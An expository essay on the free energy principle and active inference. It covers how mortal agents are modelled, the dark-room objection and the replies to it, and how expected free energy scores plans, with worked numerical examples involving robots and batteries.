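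*On Bayesian Mechanics* uses this version to reject the complaint that the principle requires steady states or ergodicity. The reply succeeds, and it lets the principle cover things that grow, age and die. But it also changes the claim, because a system's characteristic paths are now the ones it would follow if left undisturbed. Friston and colleagues call these its preferred trajectories, though "preferred" here means only "most likely". If left undisturbed, a robot with a nearly flat battery and no charging routine will come to a standstill, and it follows that path as closely as it would any other.

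*On Bayesian Mechanics* acknowledges that the path result is more minimal than the steady-state one and does not specify the form of a system's motion. The path result also applies only to systems large enough for their noise to average out, since only these always follow their most likely path. This restriction matters for a mortal agent because noise may be what kills it.

The least surprising path also depends on the length of the period. The three-state agent can illustrate this, although it moves in jumps and the theorem concerns continuous motion. If the agent starts fed, the probability that it stays fed throughout is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is 0.023 for 17 steps and 0.018 for 18. The path on which it turns hungry at the first step, dies at the second and stays dead has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, however long the period. The least surprising path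 over 17 steps is therefore the one on which the agent stays fed, but over 18 steps it is the one on which the agent dies as soon as possible.

Without the steady-state assumption, the mathematics therefore no longer implies that a mortal system must head for death, but it does not imply that the system will survive either. Friston and colleagues add that nobody can observe a system's internal states directly, so one can say only that the system looks as if it were inferring what lies outside it. Whether it also looks as if it were protecting itself depends on its particular equations.

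### Safe for good, or not dead yet

McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, include death in their mathematical model. Building on Ashby, they call the set of states within an agent's viability bounds its viability region. Ordinary differential equations govern the agent's motion only inside this region. If the agent reaches the edge while moving outwards, it dies, and the model drops its variables and continues with the environment alone.

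On this view, death happens before a system reaches its long-run state. McShaffrey and Beer remark that by the time a body reaches thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, the organism is long dead. A theory that describes only the state in which a system finally settles therefore leaves out the organism's death, which is the event that matters.

The viability region contains asymptotically viable states, from which the agent never dies, and transiently viable states, from which it will cross the region's edge at some definite time. Suppose a robot uses one per cent of its charge per minute, shuts down for good at five per cent and is ten minutes from its charger. If it sets out with 20 per cent, it arrives with 10. If it sets out with 14 per cent, it shuts down after nine minutes, one minute short of the charger. In standard equations without a viability limit, the robot would reach the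 charger on the second trip too, so both starting points would lead to the same healthy, fully charged state.

For this reason, McShaffrey and Beer add new boundaries to the usual maps of where a system's trajectories lead. These boundaries separate starting points by whether the agent dies and, if so, by which constraint it breaks. They apply the method to a network inside a cell, a behaving cell with the same physiology, and a pair of coupled cell networks. The paired case needs extra care because one agent's death changes the environment the other has to survive in.

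The method handles deterministic models, so it does not apply directly to an agent that dies by chance. In the three-state example, every living agent eventually dies with probability one, so each is only "not dead yet", and the useful comparison is between expected lifetimes of 40 and 35 steps. The distinction still weakens any inference from a finite record. A robot that has run for a year may be safe for good or may fail within a week, and its past states may not be enough to tell which. Asymptotic viability also does not imply any effort to survive, since a robot that relies on a technician to charge it can be asymptotically viable. The method tests whether a given agent will last, once someone has specified the constraints.

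### How three objectives score death

An engineer might hope to make an agent avoid death by giving it a general objective instead of a list of preferences. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) compares active inference with two such objectives, empowerment and maximum occupancy. In all three, the motivation is intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the agent's structure and not from an external reward.

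In active inference, death is bad for an agent because the agent's model or preferences assign it a low probability. Departures from the agent's set points, such as a normal temperature or level of charge, have high free energy, and Kiefer traces the survival instinct to this. How well the aversion protects the agent depends on how closely its set points match the conditions it needs to survive.

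Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to its own later observations. Formally, it is the largest mutual information between actions and later observations that any choice of action probabilities can achieve. It is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes. A dead agent's actions convey nothing, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that sought empowerment would therefore tend to avoid dying, but only because death would leave it unable to affect what it observes. Its empowerment would also be zero if it were locked in a box where nothing it did made any difference.

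Maximum occupancy rewards an agent for the variety of its future actions and states, measured as entropy and discounted over time. Its proponents model death as a state after which nothing further happens, so death yields zero entropy from then on and the agent stays alive to keep moving. Kiefer objects that when a body dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and total entropy rises, so a realistic model should make death attractive to an agent that maximizes entropy. The agent avoids death only because its designer has already divided the world into the agent's actions and the states they affect, and counts variety only while there is an agent to act.

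Kiefer concludes that maximum occupancy implicitly requires the agent to go on existing. In the three-state example, this requirement comes from assigning zero entropy to "dead", and it protects the agent only if the agent looks far enough ahead. A hungry agent's next state is less predictable than a fed agent's, with an entropy of 0.94 nats against 0.50, and the possibility of dying contributes 0.23 nats of the 0.94. Over an unlimited future the fed agent does better, with an expected total entropy of 24.4 nats against 21.9. But if the agent discounts each further step by more than about ten per cent, hunger scores higher, and an agent that maximized the variety of its future states would choose to go hungry.

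## The dark-room thought experiment and the replies to it

The dark-room problem is that an agent that only minimizes surprise should apparently settle in the dullest place it can find, but people and other animals do not. Either they do more than minimize surprise, or surprise in the technical sense has little to do with how eventful a place is.

Versions of the dark-room worry are older than the free-energy principle. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, finds one in Freud, who in 1895 described the mind as minimizing a quantity of excitation and had to add a "reality principle" to deal with much the same difficulty. In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford described perfect prediction of the world as the cortex's goal and likened that state to Nirvana. The philosopher Colin Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, treats this remark as the original formulation of the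 worry, though Mumford meant it as an observation, not an objection.

### Thornton's dilemma

Friston, Thornton and Clark gave the problem its present form in a 2012 dialogue. Friston speaks as a physicist, Thornton as an information theorist and Clark as a philosopher.

Thornton argues that the aim of reducing surprise can't explain where a model came from, because nobody can calculate surprise without a model. He imagines going to a football match and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. He could adapt by deciding this is an athletics meeting. But the scene was surprising only under the football model, so the switch counts as reducing surprise only if the football model sets the probabilities.

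Defenders of the thesis that agents act to minimize surprise face a dilemma. If agents can have any model, then any behaviour reduces surprise under some model, and the thesis is true by definition. If agents have no model beyond the frequencies of their raw sensory data, the thesis has content but predicts stupid behaviour, such as blocking their senses or going straight to the least stimulating place they can find.

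Thornton illustrates the first half of the dilemma with four camera robots that are supposed to film a football match from good angles. All four minimize surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels then appears in the corner of the image.

| Robot | What it takes pixel colours to depend on | Surprise at the blob | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light falling on solid objects | Intermediate | Moves about to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier |
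| MIN2 | The statistics of the image itself | Very low | Nothing |
| MIN3 | The texture of neighbouring pixels | High | Wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
| MIN4 | Events in the real world, including the rules of football | Extremely high, because the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch | Flees |

None of the robots in Thornton's series behaves like a good camera operator, and MIN3 ends up in its own equivalent of the dark room. Thornton could extend the series indefinitely, because the instruction to "reduce surprise" doesn't limit how a robot assigns probabilities.

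Clark thinks the choice is less free than this suggests. If only robots that act in certain ways survive and reproduce, selection will favour some ways of calculating surprise over others. Friston agrees, and adds that one of the possible robots will have the lowest average free energy and that evolution or a designer would pick that one.

### Friston's answer

In his main reply, Friston distinguishes the entropy of the sensory signals alone, H(s), from their average surprise under the agent's model m, H(s|m), which statisticians would call a cross-entropy. A dark room minimizes H(s), but the free-energy principle concerns H(s|m).

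Suppose an agent observes only whether it is light or dark. It has adapted to daylight, and its model gives "light" a probability of 0.95 and "dark" 0.05. In a room that is always dark, the entropy of its observations, H(s), is zero, yet its average surprise is 3.00 nats. In surroundings that are light 95 per cent of the time, its average surprise is 0.20 nats, so it should leave the room. An agent adapted to caves, with the two probabilities reversed, has an average surprise of 0.05 nats in the dark and should stay. Friston points out that some creatures, called troglophiles, have evolved to live in caves.

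Friston accepts that it is a tautology to say dark-room agents can exist only if something can survive in dark rooms. He calls the tautology deliberate and compares it with natural selection, where an animal exists because it is fit and counts as fit because it exists. Klein objects that existing and being well adapted are different things. Selection requires differences in fitness among organisms that all exist, and a change in the environment can sterilize an animal without killing it. Evolution also requires reproduction, which the free energy principle hardly addresses.

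In the dialogue, Clark raises a related point that Friston never fully resolves. To say which robot has the lowest average free energy, one must first specify the job it does and the period over which to average, and Clark sees nothing in the theory that specifies either. Friston replies that the job is to minimize free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". He adds that the principle prescribes one optimal agent for each environment, and Clark wonders which of the many inhabitants of a wood that would be.

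Friston's distinction answers the objection if the agent's model is fixed, but the problem returns if the agent can also change its model. For any stream of observations, the model with the lowest average surprise is the one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies. Its average surprise then equals H(s), the quantity Friston wanted to set aside. An agent that could freely choose both its surroundings and its model could therefore minimize its average surprise by sitting in the dark and expecting darkness. By the same standard, the best camera robot would have its lens cap on and a model that expects black. A designer would reject that robot because it takes no pictures, a reason unrelated to surprise. Starvation would eliminate an animal that expected darkness and no food.

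Sims usefully separates three complaints that go under the dark-room name. The "negative problem" is to explain why a surprise-minimizer would not avoid stimulation altogether. The "positive problem" is to explain how it could come to play, explore or take advantage of an unexpected benefit. The "triviality problem" is whether the theory still has empirical content once its defenders have explained all this. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* similarly distinguishes the dark-room problem, which it dismisses as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", from the question of why agents seek out new things. That dismissal is fair for an agent with suitable, fixed expectations, but the later dispute is largely about what could fix those expectations.

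### Predicting hunger

Most people's first reply to the dark room is that its occupant would get hungry. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?*, a post on the Brains Blog, puts this in the theory's terms. We don't expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely in the long run, so prediction error builds up in the room. Relatives and landlords will also eventually come to the door.

Klein replies that predicting hunger is different from being motivated by it. Someone lying in the dark could accurately predict their growing hunger. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote his version of this prediction: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If the only aim is to avoid prediction error, correctly predicted hunger gives the person no reason to get up.

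Whether Klein is right depends on which expectations can change. After a run of "low" readings, the robot with the battery gauge came to expect another, and it then had the problem he describes. To avoid this, defenders need some predictions that evidence cannot revise.

The psychologists Sun and Firestone explain why such predictions are hard to specify. On Clark's account, wanting a glass of water is predicting that one is drinking it, and the mismatch with reality prompts the drinking. But a thirsty person could also remove the mismatch by no longer predicting the drink, which may well be easier than finding water. An unrevisable prediction such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty" would rule that out. Yet people go without water when they learn that it is unsafe, fast for religious reasons or go on hunger strike. If the prediction includes these exceptions, we need to explain how they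 got there, since nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. And with enough exceptions, the prediction only describes after the fact what people do.

In a later paper, Klein sharpened this into a conflict between acting and learning. As Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum present it in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), a prediction must resist revision to drive action, but it must be open to revision for the agent to learn that something is no longer worth doing. A robot with the unrevisable prediction "I dock when my battery is low" would keep docking at a charger that had begun to damage its battery. If it could revise the prediction in the ordinary way, a long spell without a charger would count as evidence that it does not dock when low. Agents with separate desires avoid the conflict because they can change what they want without changing their beliefs about the world.

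Klein also raises an oddity he credits to Wolfgang Schwartz. Some versions of predictive processing hold that what we perceive is the brain's best current prediction. If predictions of the goal also drive action, an agent would have to hallucinate the goal to move towards it. Klein thinks predictions about actions would avoid this, since the agent could then correctly perceive both its problem and its progress.

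Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to argue instead that the paradox comes mainly from a belief inherited from traditional computational theories of the mind, that an agent should carry an accurate model of the world. The dark room is ideal for such an agent because nothing is easier to model. But a model meant to guide action can be usefully wrong, for example by continuing to predict food where there is none. The standard textbook on active inference partly agrees. In a passage that Lundh quotes, it requires the model to specify the conditions the agent needs to exist as well as how the world behaves.

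This diagnosis removes the reason to expect an agent to revise every prediction that conflicts with the facts. It leaves open which inaccurate predictions an agent should have, and an agent with the wrong ones would still die.

### Optimism and pessimism

*Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark's reply to Sun and Firestone later in 2020, argues that useful inaccuracy is a bias towards predicting outcomes that are good for the agent, such as adequate blood sugar even in a famine. The agent then acts to bring those outcomes about. A prediction's precision determines whether it drives action or is revised in light of evidence. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation of being fed. On this view, no prediction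 has to be strictly unrevisable, so the list of exceptions is unnecessary.

Suppose a robot expects its battery to be at 80 per cent, but the gauge reads 20. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped, the robot's new belief is the average of the two figures, weighted by their precision. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the gauge, the new belief is 74 per cent, which leaves a gap of 54 points between belief and reading that the robot can close only by charging. If the expectation has a ninth of the gauge's precision, the new belief is 26 per cent, and only a 6-point gap remains to prompt any action.

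Precision can turn a prediction into something like a goal. But the motivated robot believes that it has 74 per cent of its charge when it probably has far less, so it may set out for a charger it cannot reach. Junker and colleagues quote a description of such optimism as systematic misrepresentation of the environment. They also doubt that precision can do everything its defenders claim. If part of the agent adjusts precision to suit the situation, that part seems to have desires of its own. And an agent cannot use precision to choose between two incompatible actions whose predictions are equally precise, so it faces the same problem as the donkey in the old puzzle that stands between two equal bales of hay.

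In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object to the word "optimistic". To be optimistic is roughly to predict that what one wants will happen. For most people, a feast with friends is an optimistic prediction, but for an ascetic it might be a day of solitary meditation. We have to know an agent's desires to tell which of its predictions are optimistic, so the word brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do without them. They argue that defining optimism by evolutionary advantage would not help, because the ascetic's hopes do not follow evolutionary drives.

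Sun and Firestone then turn to predictions that people hope will prove false. Someone going out for the evening may predict drinking too much, and so carry less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If people act to make their predictions come true, this person should drink more, and the friends, who now predict the same thing, should encourage it. People who foresee a stock-market crash do not try to cause it, and people who expect their candidate to lose do not canvass for the opponent. Defenders of the theory could say that the person's real prediction is different, or that it has the form "I'll drink too much or I'll prevent it". Sun and Firestone think the first answer implies that people are implausibly ignorant of their own minds, and the second gives no way to limit the alternatives.

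Van de Cruys and colleagues could answer that pessimistic predictions have low precision when the agent selects actions. That would explain the cases, but only by separating the confident predictions the agent wants to come true from those it doesn't, which is the distinction at issue.

Junker and colleagues suggest a solution, arguing that "predictive processing" now covers two theories. The optimistic theory, which Van de Cruys and colleagues defend, relies only on stubborn predictions. The more recent theory, which Junker and colleagues call preference predictive processing, relies on prior preferences and expected free energy.

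The standard models store the agent's beliefs about its world in two tables of probabilities, labelled A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, labelled C. An agent that prefers to see red but has only seen blue can come to expect blue everywhere and still prefer red. It has both beliefs and desires, even if the literature calls both "prior beliefs". Klein's objection does not apply to such an agent, because it can expect hunger with complete confidence and still act to prevent it. Pessimistic predictions are not a problem either, since the agent's predictions are no longer also its goals.

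An agent's preferences stay separate from its beliefs only if it revises the two differently. Junker and colleagues discuss a scheme in which an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. In simulations, when such an agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it came to prefer the obstacles. By the same rule, an agent left in a dark room would come to prefer the dark.

This reply is a serious concession for those who hoped to explain all behaviour by prediction alone, because it brings back desires under another name. It is not a problem for engineers, who can give a robot a table of preferred battery levels without having to defend a theory of the mind.

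### Curiosity and the comfortable room

An agent with preferences about its body will leave an empty room when it gets hungry. Sun and Firestone therefore imagine a Homeostatic Room, which has an intravenous drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to stay within its normal limits. An agent whose expectations concerned only its body should find this room ideal, but they think a person probably wouldn't stay.

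One reply extends the agent's expectations to include friends, hikes and everything else a person might leave the dark room for. An ascetic would need a different list, so this reply risks assuming every desire it was meant to explain. The other reply is that the agent leaves the room out of curiosity.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimizes prediction error over a long period has to learn about its world, because what it learns now lets it predict and act better later. Leaving the dark room raises error for a while but lowers it in the long run. In their formal version, the score for a plan includes a term that rewards expected information. They stress that this term follows from the mathematics once the agent considers sequences of future actions, so it doesn't have to be added separately.

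Sun and Firestone anticipated this reply and remain unsatisfied. Seth and colleagues do not say how long the long run is, and a day, a lifetime and the history of a species would all give different predictions. People also do things that teach them little, such as replaying favourite songs and rereading poems they know well. A terminally ill patient who takes an exciting trip has no distant future in which to use what the trip teaches. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry, but they call such behaviour rare. Sun and Firestone answer that art, personal growth and moral life are central to being human.

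Another limit, which matters more for machines, is that curiosity can draw an agent out of the room only while it expects to learn something new. Once it has learned all it can about a simple world, the reward for information runs out, and its other preferences determine where it goes. If it has no other preferences, it has no reason to stay out of the dark room.

Exploration is only part of the positive problem. Sims discusses several cases from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be surprising. Sims replies that people also have deeper expectations, such as having enough to eat, and that the winnings would help meet them. This reply seems right for the lottery, but it leaves the theorist to decide after the fact which expectation is deeper.

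The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the dark-room objection in his book *Living on Earth* (2024). He writes that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room. Since that is a biological dead end, he concludes that perception and action must also have some other purpose. In a 2026 review of the standard textbook, Lundh replies that the objection does not apply to the free energy principle, because human models include a preference for light and a drive to explore by sight. He quotes Friston's remark that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty.

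Lundh's reply refutes the idea that surprise-minimizers must dislike stimulation. It is weaker against Godfrey-Smith's conclusion, because it relies on preferences that specify what the surprise is for. Lundh himself writes that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions, and he finds it hard to accept that bacteria have beliefs about which states are likely. He ends by calling for a much more detailed account of what generative models contain.

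### The charge of triviality

One reply to the dark-room problem is that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. Sun and Firestone compare this reply to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's defence of behaviourism, which explained behaviour by reinforcement. People talk to themselves when alone, and children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner said that they reinforce themselves. In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" used in this way explained nothing, because one could say the same of anything a person did.

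Thornton's dilemma also applies to the content of the model. The self-prediction explanation is false if people have no such predictions about themselves, and trivial if theorists may add a prediction whenever they need one. They could then explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stand still.

In 2020, Seth and colleagues defended the free energy principle as a framework that should be judged by the testable models it inspires, since we shouldn't expect to test it directly. Sun and Firestone accept that a framework can't be false in the way a hypothesis can, but they ask which mental phenomena this one usefully explains. They point out that nobody could falsify reinforcement either, yet the claim that it accounts for everything people do turned out to be wrong.

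Van de Cruys and colleagues, by contrast, say that the theory makes highly testable claims, because once someone specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. They add that explanations in terms of desire can be just as circular, as when we say that people give to charity because they want to act charitably.

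The second answer is better, but the test then depends on independent evidence of the initial expectations. Theorists mostly infer a person's initial expectations from the behaviour they want to explain.

Sims connects the charge to how much each version of the theory tries to cover. If some behaviour comes from simple reward-seeking that does not minimize surprise, all three of his problems disappear, but the theory no longer offers a single principle for the whole mind. If the brain only minimizes prediction error, expectations about the body keep it out of the dark room, but the theory still has to explain where those expectations came from and why they don't update. The free energy principle can supply an origin by treating evolution as a kind of inference, in which each generation updates the expectations built into bodies, but this broadest version also faces the greatest threat of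 triviality. Sims's example is the daily clock of cyanobacteria, which encodes an expectation of day and night and resets when the light doesn't match it.

Klein concludes that tautologies can give us reason to believe that something is so, but do not explain why it happens. He grants that the principle may avoid the dark-room problem if it is treated as an idealization, like the frictionless plane in physics, which is useful but literally false. Sims is less troubled by this, because the laws of physics may be idealizations of the same kind and still guide research.

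Klein also wrote a letter for the 2020 exchange, *Predictive processing*, which he archived when it proved too compressed to publish. He sets the dark room aside and asks whether the proposed mechanism would be fast enough to keep an animal alive. In standard versions of predictive processing, the higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their predictions. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain has to keep guessing. With a thousand equally likely possibilities, that would take about 500 guesses on average. If the signal carries enough detail to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent the description itself, which needs only ten bits for a thousand possibilities.

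Klein argues that a formula that fits behaviour may still misdescribe the mechanism behind it, and that survival depends on how fast the mechanism works and how many resources it uses. An answer that arrives only in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching. He accepts that error signals are useful in some tasks, such as controlling movement and learning from rewards. But he adds that Conant and Ashby, whose theorem about regulators Friston cites in the 2012 dialogue, called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior".

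### From people to machines

The dark-room thought experiment is persuasive because everyone already knows that people do not stay in dark rooms, so a theory that implies they do must be wrong or incomplete. We have no comparable prior knowledge about artificial agents. If the mathematics implies that a certain robot will stay in front of a tartan flag, that prediction may be correct, and some simulated agents do settle in quiet places.

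The Homeostatic Room similarly takes on a different meaning for a robot, as a charging dock in a sheltered corner. A robot that preferred only a full battery would stay there indefinitely, preserving itself very well but doing no work, and this would not be paradoxical.

The charge of triviality is also weaker for machines. An engineer can write down a robot's preferences before switching it on, which meets the condition that Van de Cruys and colleagues set for a test. If the robot then does something that its preferences and model do not imply, the explanation has failed. This test is harder to apply to systems that learn their expectations in training, because their designers may not know what those expectations are.

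The replies to the dark-room problem can therefore serve as rival designs for a robot. In the table, each robot starts in a dark room, with chargers and unexplored places outside.

| Robot's design | Room without a charger | Room with a charger |
|---|---|---|
| Learns all its expectations, including those about its battery | Learns to expect low readings, stays and goes flat | Stays |
| Has a fixed preference for a charged battery | Leaves to find a charger | Stays on the charger |
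| Has only curiosity | Leaves while there is more to learn, and may go flat on the way | Leaves in the same way |
| Has both the preference and curiosity | Leaves to find a charger, and may explore on the way | Explores and returns to recharge, if the preference is strong enough |

Escaping the dark room does not depend on self-preservation, or the reverse. The robot with only curiosity leaves the room but does nothing to protect itself, while the robot that stays on its charger protects itself but never leaves. In this table, self-preservation comes from the fixed preference for a charged battery. An engineer could leave that preference out, and the robot would minimize surprise just as well.

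## How an active-inference agent scores its plans

Active-inference agents compare plans by their expected free energy. A small example can show numerically how much an agent's choice to leave a dark room depends on its preferences. The formula for expected free energy also includes the reward for information that Seth and colleagues relied on in the 2020 letters. Researchers disagree about whether that reward follows from the free energy principle or is a separate addition.

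### From an observation to an action

A plan here is a sequence of actions, which the literature calls a policy. In the standard version, which Da Costa and colleagues set out in 2020, the agent repeats the same cycle at every time step:

1. It infers the present state by adjusting its beliefs to minimize variational free energy, given what it has observed so far.
2. It predicts what each plan would lead to. Table B gives the probability of each next state after each action, and table A gives the probability of each observation in each state.
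3. It scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, which it works out for every future step and adds up. A lower score is better.
4. It gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G), and takes the next action that has the most probability behind it across all plans.

The agent then observes the result and starts again. Because of step 4, it may not follow its best plan. If the best plan has a probability of 0.4 and begins with a left turn, while two others have 0.3 each and begin with a right turn, the agent turns right.

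The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With four possible actions, there are 256 four-step plans and more than a million ten-step plans. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent can stop evaluating a plan once its score falls far behind the best one, much as people do when they foresee a large loss. This saves time, but it could make a hungry agent discard a plan that begins with a long walk and ends with a meal. The agent also ignores any danger beyond the last step it considers.

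### Risk, ambiguity and information gain

For a single future step, the expected free energy of a plan π is

G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ p*(o)] + E_q[H(p(o | s))]

Here q(o | π) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, and p*(o) is the agent's prior preference over observations. The divergence between these two distributions is the plan's risk.

The other term is ambiguity, the average entropy (H) of the observations that each predicted state would produce. A gauge that gives the wrong reading one time in five contributes 0.50 nats, and a perfect one contributes nothing. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect of this term to how a person who loses their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, because the light would let them see whether the keys are there.

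If the agent's inferences are exact, the same score can also be written as

G(π) = −E_q[ln p*(o)] − E_q[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

The first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations, measured against the agent's preferences. The second term subtracts the information gain, which is how much the agent expects those observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. A plan therefore scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes or gives the agent information about the hidden state.

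*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that the first version of the formula includes information gain implicitly. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Risk contains that entropy with a minus sign, so a plan with varied predicted outcomes has a lower risk. The paper also finds that if an agent's model is linear and its sensor noise is the same everywhere, every plan has the same information gain. The term then cannot affect the choice of plan, so the agent has no effective curiosity.

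An agent that is still learning its model also subtracts two novelty terms, one for what a plan would teach it about table A and one for table B. A robot's plan to try a door therefore scores better if the robot does not know where the door leads, even if it always knows its own location.

### The dark room in numbers

Suppose an agent in a dark room compares two plans. If it stays, it will be hungry with probability 0.99. If it leaves, it will find food and be fed with probability 0.6. The agent can always tell whether it is hungry, so ambiguity is zero and each plan's score is its risk.

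If the agent prefers being fed to being hungry by 0.9 to 0.1, the risk of staying is

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.1) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.9) = 2.22 nats

and the risk of leaving is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.31 nats

The agent leaves. The table shows the same calculation for agents with other preferences, and for one with no preference except that its outcomes be predictable.

| What the agent minimizes | Staying | Leaving | Result |
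|---|---|---|---|
| G, preferring fed 0.9, hungry 0.1 | 2.22 | 0.31 | Leaves to eat |
| G, with preferences copied from life in the room (fed 0.01, hungry 0.99) | 0 | 2.09 | Stays and starves |
| G, with flat preferences (0.5 each) | 0.64 | 0.02 | Leaves, but not in order to eat |
| The entropy of its predictions | 0.06 | 0.67 | Stays |

The last agent is the one that the dark-room objection describes. Because observations in this example are unambiguous, the entropy of its predictions under each plan equals that plan's information gain. The 0.67 nats that count against leaving for this agent therefore count in favour of leaving for the other three.

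The agent with flat preferences has no interest in food and leaves only because it can't be sure what it will find outside. An agent can even prefer hunger and still leave. With these probabilities, it leaves as long as its preference for being fed is above 0.26.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that expected free energy "elegantly solves the dark-room problem". The table supports this for an agent with suitable preferences, but the agent in the second row uses the same formula and starves.

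The choice of plan also depends on whether the agent's preferences concern its body or its sensations. Suppose it has a third plan: stay in the room and block its hunger signal so that it always senses "fed". If it prefers to *sense* "fed" by 0.9 to 0.1, blocking the signal scores 0.11 nats, which beats going out for food at 0.31. If it prefers to *be* fed by the same margin, blocking the signal still scores 2.22, so the agent goes out. This protection works only if the agent's model includes the fact that a blocked signal carries no information about hunger.

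Friston remarked that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the lights, but whether an agent does so can also depend on whether its preferences are over observations or states. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent sees only "dark" until it turns on the light. If it has flat preferences over the three things it might see, turning on the light scores better, at 0.41 nats against 1.10 for sitting in the dark. If it has flat preferences over the four possible states of the room (light on or off, food left or right), both plans score 0.69, so it has no reason to turn on the light. Da Costa and colleagues use switching on a light as an example of reducing ambiguity, but here ambiguity is zero under both plans, because a completely dark room reliably looks dark.

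Champion, Bowman and colleagues explain why such versions differ in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. They compare four formulas that the literature presents as expected free energy. The two in the previous section are equal. The other two, which use preferences over states, are equal to each other but can be higher than the first two. All four are equal if each state has its own observation that unmistakably identifies it.

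Preferences over observations and over states can also be incompatible. In an example from Champion and colleagues, each of two states produces its matching observation 60 per cent of the time. A preference of 0.8 for one observation would then require preferences of 2 and −1 over the states, which cannot be probabilities. If a robot's battery gauge is right 60 per cent of the time, no preference about the battery itself is equivalent to wanting an "adequate" reading 80 per cent of the time. Designers therefore cannot always translate one kind of preference into the other, though Champion and colleagues stress that they can still build a working agent with one kind.

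### Preferences, forecasts and rewards

A forecast is what the agent thinks will happen if it follows a plan. In the dark-room example, the forecast for staying is a 0.99 probability of being hungry, whatever the agent prefers. A preference is the distribution the agent compares this forecast with. Champion and colleagues call these the forecast and target distributions, and complain that earlier papers used P(o) for both the preferences and the model's own probability of an observation. That notation makes it easy to mistake "this agent is usually fed" for "this agent seeks food".

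Calling a preference a "prior belief" encourages the same mistake, but there is a reason for the term. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, explain that the agent supposes that it has achieved its goals and works out which actions would most probably have led there. The forum post *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want* applies this to a choice between a dark room and a room with good but unknown food behind a closed door. Someone who likes food predicts that they will go to it, so going there is the less surprising action now, even though the meal itself may surprise them more than darkness would.

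This way of reasoning can make an agent too optimistic. If it assumes it was fed, it will also infer that food was there, although the chance of that was only 0.6. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes this as a known problem with planning by inference, in which the agent acts as if random events will favor its goals. The paper cites a correction that stops the agent from treating random events as something it can influence, which a robot with little charge left would need.

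A reward is a number attached to an outcome. Nuijten and colleagues note that a designer can turn rewards into preferences by making each preference proportional to e raised to the reward. Preferences of 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry then correspond to a reward that is 2.20 higher for being fed. But an active-inference agent uses these numbers differently from an agent that maximizes reward.

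Doubling every reward doesn't change what a reward maximizer does, but it makes an active-inference agent value food more relative to information. The agent's preference for food rises from 0.9 to 0.99, because the odds go from 9:1 to 81:1. The size of the rewards therefore determines how much danger the agent will accept to get information.

An active-inference agent also tries to match its preferences, which doesn't always mean getting as much as possible of what it prefers. Suppose the agent has a preference of 0.9 for eating and can choose between a certain meal and one that it will get nine times in ten. The certain meal scores 0.11 nats, and the uncertain one scores zero because its probabilities match the preference exactly. Lower scores are better, so the agent chooses the uncertain meal and goes hungry one time in ten. With a preference of 0.999, the certain meal scores 0.001 and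 the uncertain one 0.37, so the agent takes the certain meal.

If the outcomes were life and death, an agent whose preferences give life a probability of 0.999 would slightly favour a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death over one with no chance of death. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* recommends expected free energy for uses such as robot-assisted surgery because it leads to risk-averse decisions. This is true for plans that make a disfavoured outcome much more likely than the preferences specify, but the agent does not necessarily make such outcomes as rare as it can.

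### Where the information-gain term comes from

Those who derive curiosity from the free energy principle usually argue that an agent which minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, or it would choose plans that raise its free energy. They conclude that, since the agent doesn't know its future observations, it must minimize the free energy it expects.

Millidge and colleagues accept that argument but deny that it leads to the usual formula. They condition ordinary free energy on a plan and average it over predicted observations. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is an upper bound on expected surprise, just as ordinary free energy is on surprise. But it penalizes information gain, much as ordinary free energy penalizes complexity in perception.

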